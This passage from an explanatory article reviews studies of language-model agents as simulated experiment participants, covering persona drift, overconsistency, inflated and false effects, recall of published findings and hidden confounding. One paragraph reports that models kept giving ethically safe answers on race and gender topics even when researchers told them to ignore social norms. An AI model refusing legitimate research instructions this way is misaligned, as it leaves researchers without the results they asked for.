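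The same model could also be patient in one setting and impatient in another. For Mistral Small 3.1, d was about 0.64 when Cook and colleagues presented the problem as a job search and 0.18 when they presented it as the sale of a financial asset. A figure measured in one of these settings would be badly wrong in the other. The leading commercial models may be steadier, but the researchers left them out so that others could reproduce the results.

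### Personas that fade

In a long simulation, the persona usually stays at the top of the text while the record of events grows beneath it. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) examined how well seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, keep to a persona under these conditions. The personas described people with strong, moderate or few symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Psychologists have an ADHD questionnaire with one version for the person to fill in and another for an observer.

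Separate conversations with the same persona gave very similar results, but within a conversation of 18 turns, the results of the two questionnaires diverged. Between turn 6 and turn 18, the agents' own answers changed by no more than 0.2 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 36. Three language models acting as observers, however, saw fewer symptoms as the conversation went on, and their average score for the personas with strong symptoms fell by 3.5 points. An agent could still describe its persona accurately after it had stopped behaving much like that persona, so giving the agent a questionnaire at the end of a simulation would not reveal the problem.

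A newer experiment found a much steeper decline. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. A simulated student with ADHD told a friend about the school day, and four language models rated the student's symptoms every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54. Without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

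The researchers tried several ways of preventing this. The final score was 13.2 when they repeated the full persona three times during the conversation, and 10.9 when they used a two-sentence reminder. Waiting until the persona had visibly faded before intervening worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The best method used another language model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write instructions about whatever had changed. The score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9 with this method.

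It is unclear how much of this decline differs from human behaviour. The raters saw only the latest four messages, and a real student who has already told a friend about the lost homework may well move on to something else. The ratings seem sound, since five psychologists who read 20 texts by simulated people agreed closely with the language models' ratings. But *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that this agreement does not validate the personas against people who have ADHD.

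In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Over time, the characters' scores on a personality test moved away from their intended values and towards those of the same model without a persona. The effect was stronger when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character. All the dialogues were well below the limit on how much text the models could process.

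Agents built on a language model can drift from their assigned preferences towards the model's default behaviour as a helpful assistant, which is unlike what happens when a person tires of a subject. If all the agents in a simulated society drift towards the same default, they will become more alike, and a researcher could easily mistake this for people converging on a shared opinion.

### How steady people are

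The premise compares simulated participants with people, and people are not very steady. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered participants pairs of bets like these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the first, safer bet when they have to pick one, but name a higher price for the second when asked what each is worth to them. Of the 173 participants in one experiment, 73 per cent did this in every pair where they had picked the safer bet. Economists call this a preference reversal, and it is as much a contradiction as the coffee and tea purchases.

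Slovic later argued that people often have no existing preference to report and construct one when asked, so the wording of the question affects the answer. Asking for a price, for example, draws attention to the $16 because both are sums of money. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number for items such as wine or a computer keyboard. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers above the median named sums 57 to 107 per cent higher than those with numbers below it. An irrelevant number had influenced their answers, but nearly all of them still valued the better wine above the ordinary one. Later experiments of this kind have often found weaker effects.

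Some measures of people's attitudes to risk are more stable than others. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 different measures of risk-taking and repeated them with 109 of the participants after six months. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were fairly stable, but their behaviour in gambling tasks was considerably less so. A simulated persona's stated attitude to risk may therefore stay the same while its bets vary, as a person's do.

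In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, work and family, and asked Americans which life they would prefer for themselves. Four weeks later, 2,051 of the respondents saw one of their pairs again, and 74 per cent made the same choice. GPT-5.4, which received the same pairs twice in separate requests, repeated its choice about 92 per cent of the time, or 94 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Researchers who build models of named individuals often judge those models against human retest figures like the 74 per cent here.

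Abdel Haq and colleagues explain the human figure by supposing that people choose at random in a share r of cases and otherwise follow a fixed preference. Two answers then match with probability

½ + ½ × (1 − r)²

because both follow the preference with probability (1 − r)², and otherwise they match half the time. For people, r comes out at 30 per cent, since ½ + ½ × 0.7² is about 0.74. For GPT-5.4 it is 9 per cent, or 6 per cent with reasoning. The comparison flatters the model somewhat, since four weeks passed for the people and no time at all for GPT-5.4, but the difference is large.

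Language models are also unusually consistent in questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a respondent's answers to related questions go together. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) reports an average alpha of 0.87 for language models and 0.75 for people, and the models scored higher on 16 of 18 psychological scales.

### When consistency is a fault

Whether too much consistency matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Abdel Haq and colleagues want to estimate Americans' typical preferences, such as how much income they would give up for a longer life, rather than reproduce the spread of human answers. Random answers make that estimate harder, so a model that gives fewer of them can be an advantage. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

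A researcher who wants to know what people will do has to account for their inconsistency. For example, suppose punishment raises agents' contributions as much as people's, but the agents' contributions have half the standard deviation. The standardised effect size is then twice as large, and punishment appears much more reliable than it is.

Occasional lapses can also change what happens to a group. Suppose four players start by contributing 10 points each, and then each contributes the group's average from the previous round. They keep giving 10 until one of them carelessly gives 2 in a single round. The average then drops to 8, and everyone gives 8 from then on. A simulation whose agents never lapse would miss this decline, even though it correctly describes how the players respond to one another.

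Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, could make the agents less consistent, but not necessarily in the way people are. People who reverse their preferences mostly choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Agents that answered at random would reverse about equally often in both directions, and agents that never contradicted themselves would not reverse at all. Either would be misleading in a study of whether people should choose insurance from a list or state what they would pay for it.

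The premise should therefore require something other than constancy:

> Over the period the simulation covers, simulated participants repeat, contradict and change their choices about as often as the people they represent, and in the same circumstances.

Under this version, a gradual change in an agent's behaviour is acceptable if people change in the same way. To check for changes that people would not show, a researcher can measure an agent's preferences, add a long conversation about something irrelevant, and measure them again. If the agent has become noticeably more generous, the cause is probably the length of the text, since nothing in the simulated events would explain the change.

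The life stories can provide a test of repetition:

> Simulated American adults who choose between the same two life stories twice, four weeks apart, will make the same choice in 69 to 79 per cent of cases. A share outside that range counts as a failure.

GPT-5.4's 92 per cent lies well outside the range. To make the test fair, the researcher would have to simulate the four weeks between the two choices or ask people again after a much shorter time.

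Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, tested models against human norms for day-to-day variation. They created 300 imaginary employees and wrote an account of six working days for each. Every model read the same accounts and rated how engaged, creative and trusting the employee felt at the end of each day, and how safe they felt speaking up. Human ratings of this kind vary partly because of lasting differences between people and partly because each person has good and bad days. For 26 of the 34 models that completed the task, the balance between these two sources of variation was roughly the same as in people. The models matched human norms less closely on how one person's feelings rise and fall together, and on the overall distribution of the ratings.

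Larger models were not reliably better at matching the human amount of day-to-day variation. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-size open model from 2024, came closest, so researchers cannot assume that a more capable model will vary in a more human way.

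## Human-like responses to experimental treatments

The housing co-operative wants to know what its residents would do if it introduced fines. Its simulation is useful only if simulated participants respond to a treatment as people do. That premise can mean three things:

- Direction: if fines raise people's contributions to the repair fund, they raise the agents' contributions too.
- Size: fines raise both by a similar amount.
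- No false effects: if something makes no difference to people, such as printing the payment notice on blue paper, it makes no difference to the agents.

Agents that react strongly to every treatment can get the direction of every real effect right but its size wrong, and they can show effects where people would show none. If agents never react, the simulation produces no false effects but misses all the real ones. If the co-operative has ten proposals for raising contributions, it needs agents that ignore the useless ones, because it has no reason to prefer any proposal when all ten succeed in the simulation.

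Each claim needs a tolerance. To test for false effects, a researcher might pick treatments whose effect sizes in large human studies were between −0.1 and 0.1. The simulation would fail if more than one in ten of these treatments had an effect on the agents outside that range.

### Twelve classic experiments, rebuilt

Liu and colleagues tested the direction and size of effects with HumanStudy-Bench, a benchmark of published experiments that they rewrote so that language models can take part. They chose 12 studies, published between 1946 and 2003, from about 100 candidates. The original papers had to describe the materials, conditions and analysis in enough detail for a text version, and the experiments could not require special equipment. Four of the studies cover individual judgement, four cover strategic games and four cover social psychology. In one, participants estimate a quantity after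 seeing an arbitrary high or low number. In another, they guess a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess, such as two thirds.

Liu and colleagues scored 45 hypotheses from these studies, all of which have some support from later human research. For 21 of them, a later experiment or meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) tested the same comparison or a very similar one and found an effect in the same direction. For the other 24, later research supports the broader effect but did not test that exact comparison. They left out hypotheses with mixed or contrary follow-up results, and those for which they found no follow-up.

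A language model helped to extract each study's design and statistics, and human reviewers checked every value against the original paper. The program then gives each agent the task, assigns agents to the original conditions and runs the original statistical tests on their answers. The 12 studies need 6,588 simulated participants in total, with the same number in each condition as in the human experiments. Matching these numbers matters because statistical tests become more sensitive as samples grow, and agents are so easy to add that a researcher could make almost any difference significant by using more of them.

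Ten models each simulated the participants under four designs. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and six open models. Most were small or fast, and none was its developer's strongest.

| Design | What the model receives besides the task |
| --- | --- |
| Blank | Nothing |
| Role-play | An instruction to take part in a psychology experiment as a human participant |
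| Demographic | The same instruction, with details such as age, gender and education |
| Backstory | The demographic details and an invented account of the person's daily life, relationships and personality |

That makes 40 configurations. Running all 12 studies with one of them cost between $0.20 and $10.37.

### Scoring direction and size

One of the 12 studies is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different words. Its best-known problem concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. Some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Others choose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies. The options are the same in both versions, but in the original experiment 72 per cent of people chose the certain option when the wording was about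 saving lives, and 22 per cent did when it was about deaths.

Most of the simulated groups preferred the certain option under both wordings. To score such a result, the benchmark estimates how probable it is that the true effect is positive, negative or absent, once from the human results and once from the agents' answers. The calculation starts with a Bayes factor Λ, which expresses how much better the data fit some effect than no effect. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an effect is

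Λ / (1 + Λ)

so a Bayes factor of 49 gives 49/50, or 0.98. A further step divides this probability between the positive and negative directions. The benchmark then multiplies the human and agent probabilities for each possibility and adds the products. Suppose the human data clearly show a positive effect, while the agents' data mostly point to none:

| | Positive effect | Negative effect | No effect |
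| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Agents | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.098 | 0 | 0.017 |

The score is 0.098 + 0 + 0.017 = 0.115, which is the probability that the same possibility is true of both groups. If the agents' probabilities were identical to the human ones, the score would be 0.98² + 0.02², or about 0.96. If the agents showed an equally clear effect in the opposite direction, it would be 0.0004. Counting only significant results would not distinguish the last two cases.

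Agents can score low even when their choices shift slightly in the right direction. Suppose 90 per cent of agents chose the certain option when the wording was about saving lives, and 85 per cent when it was about deaths. With about 150 agents per wording, as in the original experiment, their score would be about 0.11, because a shift that small in groups of that size is weak evidence of any effect.

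Liu and colleagues average these scores over tests, hypotheses and studies and call the result the Probability Alignment Score.

A separate Effect Consistency Score compares effect sizes. In its simplest form, it is

1 − (average squared difference between human and agent effects) / V

where V is the variance of the human effects, plus the variance of the agents' effects, plus the squared difference between the two averages. V is the squared difference one would expect if the two sets of effects were unrelated. Exact agreement therefore gives 1, and a score of 0 means that the agents' effects are no closer to the human ones than unrelated numbers with the same averages and spread.

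Suppose three treatments have effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on people, and twice that on agents (0.4, 1.0 and 1.6). The correlation is perfect because it ignores the doubling. The average squared difference is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.31, and V is 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.55. The score, which takes the doubling into account, is 1 − 0.31/0.55, or about 0.44.

Even a new group of people would not score a perfect 1. Liu and colleagues simulated repeats of the human experiments, assuming the published effects were exactly right, and the repeats scored 0.848 for direction and 0.972 for size.

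### Half of the effects missed or reversed

The 40 configurations scored between 0.36 and 0.59 for direction. These are averages of mostly very high or very low scores on individual tests, with a quarter above 0.9 and 31 per cent below 0.1. Where the human data indicated a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results indicated no effect or the opposite one.

Even when the simulations reproduced the direction of an effect, they often got its size wrong. The simulated effect was less than half or more than twice the published one in 54 per cent of these cases, and overestimates were more common than underestimates. One exaggerated effect comes from a study by Joshua Knobe, in which a company chairman knowingly causes a side effect. When the side effect was harmful, 82 per cent of people said the chairman had brought it about intentionally, but only 23 per cent said so when it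 was helpful. In the median simulated group, the figures were 95.7 and 0 per cent. An understated effect comes from the study of drinking on campus, in which students rated the average student's comfort 1.71 points higher than their own. The median gap among agents was 0.63 points.

The best score for size was 0.292, from GPT-5 Nano with the role-play instruction. Unlike in the example with doubled effects, its effects had about the right average and spread, but the wrong treatments had the large effects. The correlation between its effects and the human ones was only about 0.30, so multiplying all its effects by the same number could not have raised the score above that.

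Richer personas brought mixed gains. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on direction for 15 hypotheses and worsened it for another 15. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, and eight of the ten models improved. However, this gain might not carry over to other experiments. When Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between sets of studies, the plausible range ran from −0.008 to 0.076. Adding a backstory left the average almost unchanged, with better results for 15 hypotheses and worse results for 11. Compared with no persona, backstories helped GPT-5 Nano and GPT OSS 120b and hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4.

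An earlier paper on the benchmark, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), describes a search for the best design for each model. Because the results are so uneven, a researcher who picks the best-performing design should test it again on experiments that were not used to choose it.

### Larger collections of experiments

Other comparisons have been much more favourable. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 US survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical survey experiment, respondents are randomly assigned different messages to read and then answer the same questions. GPT-4 predicted how a representative sample of Americans would answer in each condition, and the researchers compared these predictions across conditions to obtain the predicted effects.

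The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, at about 0.85 according to Hullman and colleagues. The predictions were roughly as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, but they were systematically too large. The economist Steve Bickley, who was not involved in the research, puts them at around twice the real size, and notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

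Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that try many treatments at once. The correlations were lower here, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason is that the treatments in a megastudy usually share a goal, such as getting people vaccinated, and often differ little in how well they work. Ranking 20 similar messages is harder than predicting which of two quite different experiments will have the larger effect.

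Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 the materials of 156 psychology and management experiments in which participants read about an imaginary situation and say how they would react. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interaction effects, where the effect of one treatment depends on another. The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones.

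In one comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, the success rate for main effects fell from 77 per cent to 42 per cent for topics such as race and gender. In *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Tsinghua University, which employs the researchers who made the comparison, attributes the fall to developers' safeguards. The models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms.

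The same account describes how the team adapted the materials when a model misunderstood a concept or kept giving identical answers. Li Ning, who led the project, compares this to highlighting key information for people who skim. If the highlighted information was part of the treatment, the agents may have noticed it more than the original participants did, which could explain some of the inflation.

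### Effects that people do not show

The most worrying result from Cui and colleagues is that when a treatment had no significant effect on people, it had a significant effect on the agents in 68 to 83 per cent of cases.

Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for treatments, and half of them would affect people. If the simulation gives significant results for 77 per cent of the ideas that work and 75 per cent of those that don't, both near the middle of the reported ranges, it will produce about 38 significant results for the first group and 37 or 38 for the second. A significant result therefore raises the chance that an idea works only from 50 per cent to about 51.

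The simulation still helps predict the direction of human effects. If the agents' reactions were significant three quarters of the time but random in direction, they would match a human effect in only about 37 per cent of cases, far below the 73 to 81 per cent that Cui and colleagues found. These models are therefore better at predicting the direction of an effect than at predicting whether there will be one.

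Li Ning's explanation is that human answers are noisy because people's minds wander, while many copies of one model remain essentially the same participant. The differences between groups come out larger and the differences within them smaller. The lack of variation alone can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose a treatment moves the average answer on a seven-point scale by 0.1, with 100 participants in each group. If the standard deviation is 1.5, as it might be for people, the shift is about half its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such groups. If the agents' standard deviation is only 0.3, the same shift is 2.4 times its standard error, above the threshold of about 2 that researchers usually use for significance. The effect size grows from 0.07 to 0.33, although the average answer moves by the same amount in both cases.

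When the standardised effect size is larger for the agents than for humans, a researcher can look for the cause by also comparing the shifts in points. If the agents' shift matches the human one, they respond correctly but vary too little. If their shift is also too large, they overreact.

Some of these apparent false effects may also be real. A study with 50 people per group will miss an effect size of 0.3 about two times out of three, so a non-significant human result can mean that the sample was too small. It would be surprising if most of the effects that Cui and colleagues found only in the simulations were real, but finding out how many are would require repeating the experiments on more people.

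HumanStudy-Bench can't help much here, because almost all of its human results show a clear effect.

### How the results fit together

The three projects seem to disagree about how well language models predict the effects of treatments.

| | Human experiments | Models | Direction or ranking | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 classic studies | Ten mostly small or fast models | Half of the directional effects missed or reversed | Over half of the matched effects off by more than a factor of two |
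| Ashokkumar and colleagues | 70 survey experiments | Mainly GPT-4 | Correlation of about 0.85 | About twice the human size |
| Cui and colleagues | 156 experiments with imaginary situations | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 | 73 to 81 per cent of main effects reproduced | Two to three times the human size |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each project measured. In the earlier example, three effects were exactly twice as large among agents. From the same data, one researcher could report a perfect correlation, another could report that the agents got every direction right, and a third could report a score of 0.44 out of 1.

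If a simulation doubles every effect, researchers can correct it by halving its predictions, and they can tell which treatment works best even without the correction. The predictions in the survey experiments seem to be exaggerated in roughly this way. On the classic studies, however, GPT-5 Nano predicted large effects in the wrong places, and no similar correction can fix that.

The human experiments also differ in whether participants have to consider what others will do, as they do in a strategic game but not in a survey that asks them to read a message and answer a question. In HumanStudy-Bench, agreement on direction was 0.18 higher on average for the social psychology studies than for the games. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the role-play instruction scored 0.62 on the social psychology studies and 0.26 on the games. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which covers nine laboratory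 experiments on business operations, also found that experiments with a single decision maker were easier for the models than those in which several participants interact, though the best of its 11 models reproduced nearly all the human conclusions.

The difficulty persists in more capable models. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. When asked whether they would buy a product at a given price, the models made choices that resembled people's once the prompt explained the experimental design. In games where participants had to work out what others knew or would do, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

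The age of the models probably does not explain the poor scores on HumanStudy-Bench, since GPT-4 is older than most of the models in that benchmark. Relying on a single small model may have contributed. When Liu and colleagues drew each simulated participant at random from the ten models, the mixed group outscored nine of the ten individual models on both measures, but it still scored only 0.52 for direction and 0.19 for size.

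### Whether the models already know the results

A simulation's success would mean much less if it came from recall. A model that read about an experiment during training may reproduce the published result instead of responding to the situation, but it could not recall the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

Asking a model whether it knows a study is a poor way to find out whether it learned the study's findings in training. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covers 133 published findings on the effects of media, and cites as reassurance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported no prior knowledge of the studies. The researchers also kept titles and authors' names out of the prompts. But a model can learn a finding from textbooks, news articles and summaries without being able to identify the source, and the experimental scenario may be enough to elicit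 it.

Publication dates allow a better test. Some of the experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected had not been published or posted anywhere before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations remained high for these experiments, so recall of their results cannot explain the correlations. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants, in which only the project by Ashokkumar and colleagues had checked predictions on new scenarios. Developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish their training data, so researchers who use those models usually have to rely on publication dates.

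An unpublished experiment can still resemble many published ones. If dozens of earlier studies show that people trust a message more when it comes from their own party, a model can predict the result of the next such study without having seen it. A human expert would do the same, and this is a good way to forecast another survey experiment. It gives less reason to trust predictions about a treatment unlike any that researchers have tried, and how far a successful test extends to new settings is a separate question.

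Training can also improve predictions for unseen experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained models on the individual answers. For studies left entirely out of the training data, the best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers, so the model had learned something about how people respond that applies beyond a single experiment.

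Liu and colleagues did not test whether models recalled the published results, although their 12 studies include some of the most famous in psychology and economics. Recall should raise a model's scores, so it is unlikely to explain the many failures. However, recognising an experiment can also make a model behave less like a person. Anyone who has read about the disease problem knows that the two wordings describe the same options and that a careful person should answer both in the same way. This may be why so many agents chose the certain option under both wordings, although the benchmark cannot show it. A new problem with the same structure, about flooded farms or lost luggage, would help to separate recognition from a real insensitivity to wording, provided that nothing else that matters to the choice changed.

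### When the human result is wrong

The human findings may also be wrong. *Replicability under the microscope*, from Aarhus University, describes a project in which 292 researchers tested findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the findings replicated, often with weaker effects. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the new ones. Agents whose responses differ from a published result may therefore still respond as people do.

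This is why Liu and colleagues scored only hypotheses with support from later research. The screening makes it unlikely that the agents lost many points for contradicting effects that don't exist. It does less to prevent unfair scores on effect size, because the benchmark still compares the agents with the original estimates. In the bargaining study, for example, the original effect was about four times as large as two later sources suggest, so if agents showed an effect of the later size, the benchmark would count it as far too weak.

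The score of 0.972 that Liu and colleagues calculated for a repeat with new people is therefore too high, since it assumes that the original effect sizes were correct. Real human groups would probably score lower, and some would miss the published effects by more than a factor of two. This makes the agents' poor scores for effect size a little less serious. But if original studies tend to exaggerate effects, the agents' overestimates are even larger than they appear.

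Simulations might even help identify doubtful findings. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that simulated results tended to agree with later human replications, particularly when the original finding had failed to replicate. The models' training data may have included reports of these failures, in which case the agreement would again reflect recall. The scoring also made failures easy to match, because the researchers counted a replication as unsuccessful when the agents' answers were too uniform to calculate an effect, which happened often at low temperatures. Under this rule, a model whose agents all gave the same answer would match every failed replication, but it would also misclassify many sound studies.

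Large new experiments offer the best protection against both recall and mistaken human findings. If researchers record the agents' answers before collecting the human ones, the model has no published result to recall, and with a large enough sample they can tell whether people respond to the treatment at all. The 70 survey experiments come fairly close to this standard, since they were preregistered and had about 1,700 participants on average.

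## Changing one thing at a time

The third premise is that editing the prompt to introduce a treatment changes only the treatment. A researcher can run the same persona twice, once with fines and once without, using prompts that are identical except for the sentence about fines, which nobody can do with a real resident. But a persona contains only a handful of facts, and the model has to supply everything else about the resident and the building.

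Suppose the extra sentence says that the co-operative fines anyone who does not pay into the repair fund. A reader could easily conclude that some residents have been refusing to pay, or that they don't trust one another. Those circumstances affect how much people give, regardless of the fines. If the agents pay more, the researcher can't tell whether they responded to the fines or to the refusals and distrust that the model inferred from the sentence. This is confounding, which occurs when something other than the treatment changes with it and also affects the outcome.

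### What random assignment does for people

If lots decide which real residents face fines and which do not, the two groups will be alike on average, because the draw cannot change anything that already existed, such as their incomes or what their neighbours did last year.

Real people have their characteristics before they receive a treatment and respond to it. According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead reads a short persona and the treatment, then fills in the remaining characteristics to fit both. In the paper's example, a 30-year-old man talks to one of two AI health coaches, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that discusses it in general terms. The model may simulate a serious athlete with the first coach and a much less active man with the second, although the starting persona is the same.

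Let x stand for a type of person and a for the coach. In a randomised trial, the average rating of coach a is

sum over all types x of P(x) × (rating that type x gives coach a)

and in the simulation it is

sum over all types x of P(x | a) × (rating that type x gives coach a)

where P(x | a) is the share of type x among the people the model plays when it has read the conversation with coach a. Say that half of real 30-year-old men are athletes, that athletes give either coach 5 out of 10, and that other men give either coach 7. A trial would find an average of 6 for both. If the model plays an athlete 80 per cent of the time with the technical coach and 20 per cent with the other, the averages are 5.4 and 6.6. The second coach appears to be better by 1.2 points, and no man in the example prefers it.

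Lin and colleagues call this "user drift" and recommend treating simulated experiments as observational studies by default. In such a study, people end up with one coach or the other for their own reasons, so the researcher has to work out how the two groups differ.

Researchers can also introduce confounding themselves. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study of cultural differences that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese participants and English prompts for American ones, so any difference between the groups could have come from the prompt language. Anyone who reads the prompts can spot this mistake, but the athlete is harder to spot because the prompt never mentions one.

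### Forty groceries at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, looked for these hidden changes in simulations of how a product's price affects how many people buy it. They took 40 products sold at Walmart, including crisps, cat food and headache tablets, and tested each at 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price in steps of 20 per cent. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

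The researchers first gave the model a prompt that stated today's price and asked it to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a competing brand cost, or how many days remained before the product expired. The model's answers for all three rose with the stated price. These things do go together in real shops, but they shouldn't in an experiment, because setting today's price at random does not change what the customer paid last time.

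Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy the product, 50 times for each product and price. They put the same question to 1,000 Americans and excluded nine who failed attention checks. Each person answered once for every product, at a random price. Among people, the share willing to buy fell steadily as the price rose. The simulated share rose at first and then fell, and did so even when they left out the price of zero. The invented expiry dates suggest one reason why the simulated share was lower at low prices, since the cheap goods were the ones about to expire.

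Some inferences of this kind are reasonable. A person who reads that a bottle of juice costs twice the usual amount may also assume that the shop is expensive and that its other brands cost more too. A simulation that reflects the same assumption is behaving like the respondent. The invented past purchase is harder to defend, because a human participant has a real one.

That gives researchers a way to check a simulation without any human data. They ask the agents about something that the treatment cannot affect and see whether the answers change. Epidemiologists call such a question a negative control outcome. Lin and colleagues measure the change by the total variation distance,

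½ × sum over all answers z of |P(z | treatment) − P(z | control)|

If half the agents report being Democrats and half Republicans in one condition, and the split is 70 to 30 in the other, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. This is equivalent to a fifth of the simulated people changing party. Even without drift, the distance is rarely exactly zero because samples differ by chance.

Lin and colleagues gave agents an age and a sex, then a leading statement that favoured one answer to a political question. In other simulations, the agents discussed a book or film with an assistant that praised or criticised it. Afterwards, the agents answered questions about their race, citizenship and politics. The answers differed substantially between conditions for most of the models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. The question about race is a better control than the ones about politics,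 because a leading statement might well affect how real people describe their politics but won't change their race.

In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models drifted very little. Lin and colleagues suggest that models drift because they are good at working out the unstated context. If so, more capable models may be more prone to drift.

For Coca-Cola, which cost $8.26 for twelve cans in the price study, the third premise could become:

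> Changing the stated price from $5 to $12 will change the average price that simulated shoppers report having paid for their last pack by no more than 25 cents. A larger change counts as failure.

### Adding the missing facts

If the problem comes from what the prompt leaves out, one remedy is to add detail. Gui and Toubia generated 500 personas for each product, with attributes such as age, income, household size and home ownership. The simulated demand curves improved on average but did not match the human ones.

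Next, for Coca-Cola, they also fixed the price of a competing brand at $8.26, so the model could no longer invent one. The simulated customers then began to buy Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and to refuse it whenever it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice what the other brand costs, and many prefer one of the two anyway.

A researcher who analyses data from real shops can account for a competitor's price without changing anyone's behaviour, because the purchases have already been made. In a simulation, the price has to go into the prompt, where it can affect the simulated customer's decision. People tend to give too much weight to whatever is in front of them, which psychologists call focalism, and facts in a prompt seem to have a similar effect on language models.

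To see what happens when personas include more facts, Gui and Toubia used a panel of people who had answered the same pricing questions and many others. They added the panel members' characteristics to the personas step by step and compared the simulated purchases with the members' real answers.

| Facts in the persona | Latest addition | Average error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | Demographic details | 22.5 |
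| 15 | How readily the person spends money | 9.7 |
| 17 | Two measures of patience | 9.9 |
| 18 | Aversion to risk | 14.1 |
| 21 | Financial literacy and skill with numbers, after aversion to losses | 17.1 |
| 25 | Attitudes to the environment, after three other traits | 20.3 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 19.3 |

Adding a single well-chosen fact more than halved the error, but most of that improvement disappeared after ten more facts were added. Gui and Toubia suggest focalism as the explanation. However, they added the facts in only one order, so it's unclear whether the later facts increased the error because of their number or their content.

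The experiments on drift suggest that it matters which facts are added to a persona. To fill in missing characteristics, Lin and colleagues asked agents in both conditions for, say, their income, picked one of the answers at random and wrote it into the persona for both conditions. In the survey test, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models. Adding religion reduced it, as did adding answers to questions written specifically for the topic. The estimated treatment effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, as one would expect if drift had been distorting them. The estimates could still be wrong after settling, and for one model, GPT-OSS 20B, the procedure did little to reduce drift in the conversations.

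The demographic facts that most simulations start with may therefore be the least useful for ensuring that a treatment changes only one thing. For the co-operative, stating whether residents have been paying on time would probably help more than giving their marital status.

### One prompt, two questions

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. Consider "The product is priced at $12. Would you buy it?" It could mean either of two things:

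- Someone has set the price at $12, and nothing else is different. Will the customer buy?
- The customer has come across the product at $12. Will the customer buy?

In the usual notation, the answer to the first is P(Y | do(D)) and the answer to the second is P(Y | D), where D is the price and Y the purchase. The "do" marks an intervention. To see how far apart the answers can be, let

Y = β × D + U

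where β is the true effect of the price and U stands for everything else that influences the purchase. If U varies along with the price, a comparison of customers at different prices gives

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

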